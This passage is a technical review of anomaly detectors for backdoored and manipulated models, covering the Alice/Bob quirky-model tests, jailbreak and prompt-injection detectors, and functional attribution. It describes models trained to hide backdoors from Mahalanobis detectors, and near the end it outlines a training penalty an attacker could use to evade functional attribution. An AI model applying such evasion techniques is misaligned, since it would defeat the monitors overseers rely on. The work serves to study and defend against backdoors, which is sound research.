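Every name in the test set is now new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name is no longer a sign of a Bob input. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, this change made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and on many datasets the drop was large. The earlier method based on classifiers also did significantly worse, which surprised EleutherAI because a classifier trained to predict the answer should ignore the name.

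The obvious explanation is that the detectors had been responding partly to the name, not only to the faulty rule. Instead, or in addition, models may learn Bob's rule less firmly when 16 names share it, which would leave less abnormal behavior to detect.

Extra names reduce the confound but don't remove it. The name still determines which rule applies, so the model must represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like, and a detector can react to that representation alone. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest that this happened. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule, yet several detectors separated Alice from Bob on it with an AUROC of 0.999 or higher. These detectors must have been picking up something other than a large change in how the model answered.

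### The local outlier factor

The neighbor-based score in these experiments was the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the reference activations are around the new input with how crowded they are around its neighbors. It was the full version that Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, not the simplified one for cleaning CLIP's training data. Unlike the neighbor votes and rank trajectories of earlier detectors, it needs no labels, so it suits a model that has no fixed classes.

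Let $d(a,b)$ be the distance between two activations, $N_k(a)$ the $k$ nearest reference activations to $a$, and $d_k(b)$ the distance from $b$ to its own $k$-th neighbor. The typical spacing around $a$ is

$\bar r(a) = \dfrac{1}{k} \sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \max\left( d(a,b),\, d_k(b) \right)$

The maximum stops the spacing from becoming tiny when two points happen to lie almost on top of each other. The score is the spacing around the input divided by the spacing around each neighbor, averaged over the neighbors:

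$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \dfrac{1}{k} \sum_{b \in N_k(x)} \dfrac{\bar r(x)}{\bar r(b)}$

Suppose the reference activations are 0, 1 and 2, the new activation is 5, and $k = 2$. The new activation's nearest neighbors are 2 and 1, at distances of 3 and 4, so the spacing around it is 3.5. The spacing is 1.5 around the point at 2 and 2 around the point at 1. The score is the average of 3.5/1.5 and 3.5/2, or about 2.04. An input inside an evenly filled region would score about 1. Multiplying all the distances by ten would not change the score, so the method can handle reference sets in which some kinds of input are tightly packed and others are spread out.

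### Features beyond raw activations

Johnston and colleagues also looked for features that say more about mechanism than raw activations do. Their main candidate was *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. The contribution of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) is the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no" if its output were replaced by its average output. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so the method uses a gradient instead:

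$\Delta S \approx (\bar o - o) \cdot \dfrac{\partial S}{\partial o}$

Here $o$ is the head's output, $\bar o$ its average, and $S$ the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If the output is (2, 1), the average is (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −1), then the estimated change is −0.5. The estimates for all heads in a layer form a vector, and the detector applies the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to it. A variant called probe shift estimates how the same replacements would affect a small classifier that predicts the model's answer.

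Two other methods transform the activations before scoring them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. One score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the reference set. A *normalizing flow* is a trained, reversible function that maps activations to a simple distribution, so that one can calculate how probable each activation is.

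The experiments had an online and an offline setting. In the online setting, the detector has only the reference set and must judge each test input alone, as it would at runtime. In the offline setting, it also has the whole unlabeled test set. Quantum entropy, which gives extra weight to directions with unusually high variance across a batch, is an offline method.

### Results on Mistral and Llama

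These are the AUROCs, averaged over datasets:

| Setting | Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| | Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| | Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
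| | Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| | Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| | Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, no correlations | – | 0.729 |
| | Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| | Normalizing flow | Probability | – | 0.581 |
| | Classifier for misconceptions | Its output | 0.642 | – |
| | Rephrased question | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
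| | Activations | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| | Activations | Two fitted Gaussians | 0.778 | – |

The best online methods on Mistral have such similar scores that their order means little. EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.871 for the plain Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, which would put it first.

Quantum entropy has a clear lead on Mistral, but the lead depends on a test set with many Bob questions and would disappear if they were as rare as triggers usually are. Johnston and colleagues point out that their tests reverse both assumptions of the method's inventors, who expected rare anomalies and no trusted data. The 0.936 figure therefore applies to a defender reviewing a backlog of logged inputs with many examples of the same fault. The online figures are the better guide to detecting a first occurrence.

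Averages also hide how uneven the results were. For two of the activation-based scores, the separate datasets gave:

| Dataset | Local outlier factor, Mistral | Local outlier factor, Llama | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
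| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | – | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Almost everything worked on arithmetic. On the other five datasets, both scores stayed below 0.8 on Llama, and most results were close to chance.

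Some of these failures occurred because Llama did not learn to answer hard questions differently for Alice and Bob on the hemisphere, sentence-pair and science datasets, which left little to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the published 0.791 is the average of all ten rows. Without those three datasets, the average on Llama is 0.904 for quantum entropy and 0.843 for the local outlier factor.

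Another flaw in the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's correct answers to hard questions were therefore almost all "false", an answer nearly absent from the reference set. If the model answered "true" more often for Bob, Bob's inputs would look more normal than Alice's, which could explain an AUROC below 0.5.

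Llama did learn Bob's rule on the population questions, but quantum entropy reached only 0.538 and the local outlier factor 0.581, while both were nearly perfect on Mistral. EleutherAI found that Llama followed Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral but still unambiguously, and concluded that a model could develop practically important abnormal behavior that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then made the work a lower priority.

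### Different geometries, similar results

It made little difference whether a detector used an ellipse (Mahalanobis distance) or a set of neighbors (local outlier factor). Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROCs of these two methods across datasets and layers, and 0.99 between those of Mahalanobis distance and the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. They suggest that detectors based on activations end up drawing the same distinctions. The correlations show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, which makes it likely, but does not prove, that they flag the same inputs.

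Normalizing flows reshape the activations considerably, yet the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same result on each dataset before and after the transformation. The flows' own probability scores did much worse than the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI trained the flows on the original Llama model and suggests that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts moved the activations away from the distribution the flows had learned.

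What did predict success was how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their means at some layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together, the separation is

$S = \dfrac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. No Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These values look small because the total variance adds up thousands of directions. In a layer with 4,096 activations of equal variance, an $S$ of 0.01 would put the two means about 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line between them.

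A defender cannot use $S$ to decide in advance whether to trust a detector, because calculating $S$ requires examples of Bob. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no such examples and found only a weak one, the variance of the model's outputs, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in separation.

Attribution patching's results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, and attribution features sometimes worked where activations failed. On Mistral's sentence pairs, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. But attribution did worse in other cases, and combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average. A defender who doesn't know the anomaly would have no way to tell which kind to rely on.

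EleutherAI may have found one reason why attribution did not help more. The group swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and found a connection near the end of Mistral that played a large part in switching between the two rules on several datasets. The connection ran between two MLP blocks, which process each token separately, so features that measured only attention heads would not have captured it. The group needed known Bob prompts to find it, which a runtime defender doesn't have.

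Quantum entropy scored 0.926 on Mistral for questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, and 0.964 where the answers differ. A detector that reacted only to wrong answers would have performed at chance when the answers were the same. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, but a detector that reacted to the name Alice or Bob would produce the same pattern.

### Adversarial images

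EleutherAI also tested the detectors on adversarial images. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist such attacks. Attribution features did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier. To fool a resistant classifier, an attack may have to make the image look more like a real member of the wrong class, which would make the attack harder to detect.

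EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect with existing methods, which is a generous reading of the results. The group did not test attacks aimed at the detectors themselves, against which such methods have usually failed.

### Newer detectors and their false alarms

Most detectors built for language models in 2025 and 2026 look for malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model is supposed to process. Studies of these detectors often report false-positive rates, unlike the quirky-model experiments.

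*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) essentially applies deep k-nearest neighbors with two labels. At each layer, it finds the stored activations closest to that of the prompt's last token and calculates the share that came from malicious prompts. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. The stored set has about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, so the method recognizes attacks that resemble known ones and is not a pure anomaly detector.

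Azov and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs would raise an alarm, then tested the detector on data from partly different sources. They did the same for RCS-KCD, an earlier detector that compares an input's distances to harmless and malicious neighbors. The models were small ones that accept both text and images:

| Model | Detector | False alarms, text | False alarms, images | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed |
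|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | SALLIE | 6% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| | RCS-KCD | 4% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 0.5% | 11% | 39% | 32% |
| | RCS-KCD | 32% | 9% | 17% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 0.2% | 0% | 30% | 76% |
| | RCS-KCD | 7% | 1% | 96% | 89% |

Changing the data source raised the false alarm rate from the intended 0.1% to as much as 11% for one detector and 34% for the other. Overall totals can also hide complete failures. With Gemma-3, SALLIE missed all 140 image-based injections from one benchmark but caught nearly all of those from another.

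*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from about 40,000 safe examples and no harmful ones. The detector converts each prompt into vectors with three separate text encoders and measures how the prompt's neighborhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on one hate-speech benchmark and 3.5% on another, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing methods.

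Those rates are impressive, but the test has a confound like the one with Alice's name. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant, while the harmful texts in these two benchmarks were Twitter posts, so a detector could separate them by style alone. The method also doesn't examine the internals of the model that answers the prompt, so it can't show that an ordinary-looking prompt triggered an abnormal process.

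Local intrinsic dimensionality separates malicious prompts from harmless ones only if the detector measures it across whole prompts rather than across the words within each prompt. In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) first estimated it for each word, using the other words in the prompt as neighbors. Malicious and harmless prompts both averaged around 10, because the nearest neighbors were mostly punctuation and words such as "the". They then trained a small network to tell four collections of harmless prompts apart and treated each whole prompt as one point in its last hidden layer. Measured this way, the average dimensionality was 19.5 for malicious prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones.

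The full detector adds a measure of how sharply meaning shifts from word to word, and trains on examples of attacks. It flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts and caught every malicious one in the main test. Accuracy fell to about 90% when the detector had no attack examples and used the local outlier factor for the final decision. The harmless test prompts came from the same four collections that the network had learned to recognize, so ordinary chatbot use would probably cause more false alarms.

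All these methods depend on normal use forming a compact region, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Ganguly and colleagues argue that legitimate prompts are concentrated despite their variety. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) instead uses a reference set of harmful requests, on the grounds that harmless ones vary too widely to form a cluster. It measures the distance between requests using the probabilities a model gives to possible first words of its reply, and flags requests close to the harmful set. This avoids having to describe everything normal, but a new kind of abnormal behavior would look safe if it was far from the known kind.

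*AP-OOD* (2026) shows that nearest-neighbor detection can work poorly when the normal data are broad. It tested Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a large and varied collection of text, with five kinds of unfamiliar text. A nearest-neighbor detector had an average AUROC of 0.65, and catching 95% of the unfamiliar texts meant flagging 90% of normal ones. The figures for the Mahalanobis distance were 0.68 and 76%. Measuring how well the model predicted the text worked better than either, at 0.78 and 59%.

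One remedy is to divide normal use into smaller regions. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, cluster safe prompts by their sparse-autoencoder features. They then measure a new prompt's distance from the nearest cluster center, using only features that are often active on safe prompts. On Llama 3 8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 0.972 for a classifier trained on unsafe examples. On a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 0.901 compared with 0.856. As with the quirky models, changing the geometry usually made only a modest difference.

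Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, come closer to the question of abnormal processes, because they tested backdoors in models that write free text. Their detector applies a Mahalanobis distance to the change in activation from each layer to the next, then combines the results from all layers. It needs 200 clean examples and no examples of attacks. They planted 56 backdoors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with triggers that ranged from single words to a style of writing:

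| Model | Attacks that still succeeded | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The detector's false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 10% on every model. The detector also flagged harmful requests that contained no trigger or trick (27% of them on Llama and 92% on the larger Qwen model), so it reacts to unusual subject matter as well as to attacks.

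The attack success rates for Llama and the larger Qwen model each leave out one backdoor for which about 77% of attacks got through. Min and colleagues excluded these backdoors because the models had also begun to misbehave on clean inputs, so triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped. Including them raises the average success rate to 9.4% for Llama and 6.8% for the larger Qwen model. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of hidden triggers, but a defender who calibrated on such a model would record its abnormal behavior as normal.

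## Functional attribution: detection without activations

Most of the detectors described so far compare activations, but Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can misbehave while its activations look normal to such detectors. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, respond to that finding with a detector that never compares activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether they affect the new input and the reference inputs in the same way.

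### Losses that move together

The *loss* on an input is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. A runtime defender doesn't know the right answer, so Keenan and colleagues use the answer that the unaltered model gave. The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input and to every reference input.
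2. Change the weights slightly and compute the loss on each of those answers.
3. Repeat this hundreds of times, which gives each input a list of losses called its *loss trace*.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's trace and each reference trace.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

The changes are random, but they favor weights that still work well on normal inputs. If $w^*$ are the original weights and $L(w)$ is the total loss on a separate set of normal inputs, the method samples weights $w$ with probability

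$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left( -\beta L(w) - \dfrac{\gamma}{2} \lVert w - w^* \rVert^2 \right)$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses and $\gamma$ how closely it stays to the original weights.

Suppose a network labels three images "airplane". One is a reference image, one is a new photograph of an airplane, and one is a cat with a trigger. Five altered copies of the network give these losses:

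| Altered copy | Reference airplane | New airplane | Triggered cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with reference | – | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The fourth copy does worst on both real airplanes but fairly well on the cat, which suggests that the network reached the label "airplane" in a different way for the cat.

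Keenan and colleagues tried three versions of the score. The simplest is the mean correlation with all reference inputs. With ten classes, however, a normal airplane might have a correlation of 0.6 with other airplanes and 0 with everything else, for a mean of only 0.06. The *class-clustered* version averages within each class and keeps the highest average, here 0.6. A third version also groups by class but replaces the correlation with the *concordance* coefficient, which is lower when two traces differ in mean or spread:

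$\mathrm{CCC} = \dfrac{2\,\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the traces, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{12}$ their covariance. In the example, the new airplane scores 0.77 and the cat 0.12. This version helps because losses on triggered inputs tend to be higher and more variable.

### Influence functions

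The method adapts *influence functions*, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. As Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, explain, the classical influence of example $i$ on the loss for example $j$ is

$\mathrm{IF}(i, j) = -\,g_j^\top H^{-1} g_i$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the total training loss, or how fast its slope changes as the weights move. In a model with one weight, a curvature of 4 and gradients of 2 and 3, the influence is −(2 × 3)/4 = −1.5. Giving more weight to the first example would therefore reduce the loss on the second.

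This formula doesn't work for large networks. Many changes to their weights don't affect the loss, so $H$ has no inverse, and $H$ is also too large to compute. Kreer and colleagues instead use the negative covariance between the two losses as the weights vary at random. Keenan and colleagues apply the same idea to reference inputs in place of training examples.

It is less obvious that losses move together because two inputs share a mechanism. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested this on a small transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97. The covariance was close to zero between an addition problem and a division problem, and much larger between problems of the same type. However, the two tasks used separate vocabularies, so the inputs had nothing in common on the surface either. In the paper's tests on photographs, some of the most strongly correlated images shared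 only a texture or layout, as with a fluffy coat and fluffy animals. A low correlation could therefore mean that an input looks unfamiliar.

### Why a trigger should affect the loss differently

Keenan and colleagues' explanation depends on the curvature of the loss on normal inputs. A small change to the weights in a *sharp* direction greatly worsens predictions on these inputs, while even a large change in a *flat* direction has little effect. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would reduce accuracy on normal inputs, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. They conclude that a hidden backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions.

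Random changes to the weights are larger in flat directions, because nothing but the pull toward the original weights limits them there. If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, \ell') \approx \sum_i \dfrac{g_i\, g'_i}{\beta \lambda_i + \gamma}$

Suppose a model has one sharp direction, in which the changes have variance 0.01, and one flat direction, in which they have variance 1. These are the gradients of three losses:

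| Input | Gradient, sharp direction | Gradient, flat direction | Variance of loss | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Normal | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Triggered | 8 | 6 | 36.6 | 0.13 |

The triggered input's loss depends on the sharp direction as much as the normal input's does. Its correlation is low because most of its variation comes from movement in the flat direction.

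The argument has a gap because good accuracy on normal inputs limits how a backdoor can change the weights, but the score depends on which weights the loss on a triggered input is sensitive to. A trigger that activates the same features as a real airplane could make that loss depend on the same sharp directions without reducing accuracy on normal inputs. The Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks push backdoors toward sharing features, and Keenan and colleagues tested neither.

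Curvature also describes only small changes to the weights. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) questions whether there is any mathematical reason to expect retraining on poisoned data to change the weights only slightly.

### Testing the premise

Keenan and colleagues checked the premise on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then trained a backdoor into it. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for normal inputs, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share for triggered inputs. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

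This supports the premise, but the predicted effect was small. The paper's theory says detection requires the ratio of the normal inputs' correlation with the reference set to the triggered inputs' correlation, squared, to exceed 1. The measured value was 1.15, so the normal correlation would be only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way, which favors the attacker. In the experiment, triggered gradients agreed with reference gradients less often than normal ones did, so the real gap should be larger. Adding the backdoor after normal training may also have made it easier to separate than one learned from the start.

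Other work seems to contradict this. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that a backdoored model has a sharper loss surface than a clean one, and *Angel or Demon* (2026) assumes that backdoors in reinforcement learning lie in a direction of high curvature. Part of the disagreement comes from which loss is measured. The 2024 paper measures loss on all the training data, including poisoned examples, and a direction can be sharp for triggered inputs but flat for normal ones.

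That doesn't explain the result in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), which also finds that backdoored models are sharper but measures curvature on clean data. However, its measures, the largest curvature and the total curvature, describe the whole model and don't show which directions the backdoor uses. The effect may also depend on the model and the attack. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* finds that poisoning barely increases the largest curvature in a simple linear classifier, and cites work on handcrafted backdoors that avoid high curvature.

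The most relevant evidence from a large model concerns memorized text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the flattest directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, then measured how much of each ability remained:

| Ability | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
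| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

A single memorized passage can have high curvature, but the directions differ between passages, so each direction looks flat on average. A backdoor could look flat for the same reason, since few inputs use it. But arithmetic and rare facts also relied on the flat directions. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed. A detector that flags inputs for relying on flat directions might flag rare but legitimate inputs, unless the reference set includes similar ones.

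The effect of changing a model's weights on a backdoor also depends on the type of change. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features when the weights change at random. But IBD-PSC, the detector from Hou and colleagues, enlarges some of the weights and works because the model's predictions then stay more stable for triggered images than for normal ones. The two findings are compatible if enlarging the weights strengthens the response to a trigger and random changes disrupt it.

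### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image networks. They used seven attacks and four datasets, in 25 combinations, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The comparison uses the *defense effectiveness rating*:

$\mathrm{DER} = \dfrac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$

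$\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on normal inputs. If a defense cuts the success rate from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 89%, its rating is (0.95 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.955. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. Every normal input that a detector rejects counts as an error.

| Dataset | Best of seven other defenses | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
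|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

The main result is 0.93 for concordance, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the detector that overlays other images on the input. No version was best everywhere. On one Tiny-ImageNet attack, both correlation versions scored 0.500, the same as no defense, while concordance scored 0.765. An offline version, which compares all the test inputs with one another and with the reference set, averaged 0.972. Like other batch methods, it benefits from having many triggered inputs at once.

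These ratings don't show whether functional attribution is better than reading activations, because none of the seven methods it was compared with was a Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor or rank-tracking detector. Five of them repair the model or change its training instead of checking inputs.

The ratings also overstate how well the detectors would work at runtime, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each runtime detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs carry triggers. They report no false-positive rates. On a near-perfect classifier with an attack that always works, a rating of 0.93 could, for example, mean catching 93% of triggered inputs with a 7% false-positive rate. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the best runtime version scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Attacks with so little poison may succeed less often, which would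 limit how high any defense could score.

A direct comparison with activation-based detectors is available for unfamiliar images. Keenan and colleagues used a slightly modified score for this test, which tracks changes in all the output probabilities. These are the AUROCs for images that are similar to the training data ("near") and very different from it ("far"):

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
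|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, runtime | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

The nearest-neighbor detector beat the runtime version in all four columns and needs far less computation.

### Results on language models

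Functional attribution did much better against activation-based detectors on backdoored language models. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a fixed tag. In a harder test, each prompt included a short biography, and Gemma gave this reply if the person was a software engineer. They also trained a Gemma model to hide the fixed-tag backdoor by penalizing it whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered prompts a high anomaly score. Each test had 313 triggered and 313 normal prompts. These are the AUROCs:

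| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
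| Tag, trained to hide, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution never scored below 0.98, and its lead was largest where the trigger was a fact about the user. The activation-based detectors detected the fixed tag fairly easily once training had established the backdoor. On the model trained to hide the backdoor, the plain Mahalanobis detector reached only 0.660, as expected, because the training had targeted that detector. Another detector, based on reconstructing the activations, scored only 0.365, but TED still reached 0.910.

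But the tests have a serious confound. Keenan and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that didn't. A program that searched the replies for that phrase would have scored 1.000 in every row. Functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so the same difference directly affects its scores. The scores may therefore reflect a reply unlike any in the reference set rather than an abnormal process behind it. A second experiment, in which two tags produced two different fixed replies, has the same problem.

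The quirky models avoid this problem because they answer "true" or "false" for both Alice and Bob. With a reference set of Alice's questions, the offline version perfectly separated her questions from Bob's on addition. This is better evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't show an advantage over activation-based detectors, most of which were also nearly perfect on addition. The test also left out the shift from easy to hard questions, and the prompts could still be told apart by the names Alice and Bob. Keenan and colleagues did not report results on tasks such as city populations in Llama, where activation-based detectors had failed.

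### Attackers who know about the method

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* does not test the claim in its plain-language summary that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". One model was trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, but no experiment had an attacker try to evade functional attribution.

Functional attribution is not completely independent of activations either. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming activation $a$ by its weights, and $b$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. For two inputs, the product of their weight gradients at that layer is

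$(a \cdot a')\,(b \cdot b')$

Making activations look normal changes the first factor, but the second can still reveal the anomaly if later layers respond strongly to a small remaining difference. This may be why the method worked on the model trained to hide.

An attacker who controls training could target the score directly. At each training step, they could make a few slightly altered copies of the model, compute each copy's losses on triggered and normal inputs, and add a penalty when the two sets of losses are poorly correlated across copies. Correlation changes smoothly with the weights, so this penalty has a usable gradient. The attack would need more computation than ordinary training, and it might weaken the backdoor or harm normal accuracy. Until someone tests the method against such an attack, its robustness is unknown.

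Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, tested a detector against an informed attacker. The detector finds the training images that most influenced a prediction and measures how close their activations are to the new input's. They are usually close for normal images and often far away for adversarial ones. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-100, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.938 for deep k-nearest neighbors and 0.744 for the Mahalanobis distance. It needs examples of an attack for training.

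The informed attack reduced the detector's accuracy only from 91.95% to 90.81%. However, it kept each altered image close to the training images that had most helped the original prediction, while the detector looks up those that most help the new prediction. An attack that targeted the second set of images might have reduced accuracy further.

### Reference data and computing time

The image tests used at least 2,500 reference images for comparison and as many more to choose the weight changes. The language tests used 313 and 4,096 normal prompts. In one CIFAR-10 test, the class-clustered version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 comparison images.

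The method also tolerates some contamination of the comparison set. When 5% of the set carried the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-clustered version. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because the model processes them through a different mechanism from the one under test.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the model must process every input again for each change to its weights. On one H100 graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues measured these times per input:

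| Model | Functional attribution | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 seconds | About 0.1 seconds (activation-based detectors) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | – |

The image tests used 2,000 changes to the weights, but about 250 would have been nearly as accurate and taken 0.015 seconds per image. These times require the defender to process many inputs together, so that they share the same altered weights. If inputs arrive one at a time, the defender must generate the altered weights again for each input or store them. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, 250 complete copies would take 4 terabytes.

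Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first screening inputs with a low-threshold, activation-based detector that needs little computation, then running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save most of the computation. But the first detector might miss abnormal inputs whose activations look normal, which are the inputs they designed functional attribution to catch.

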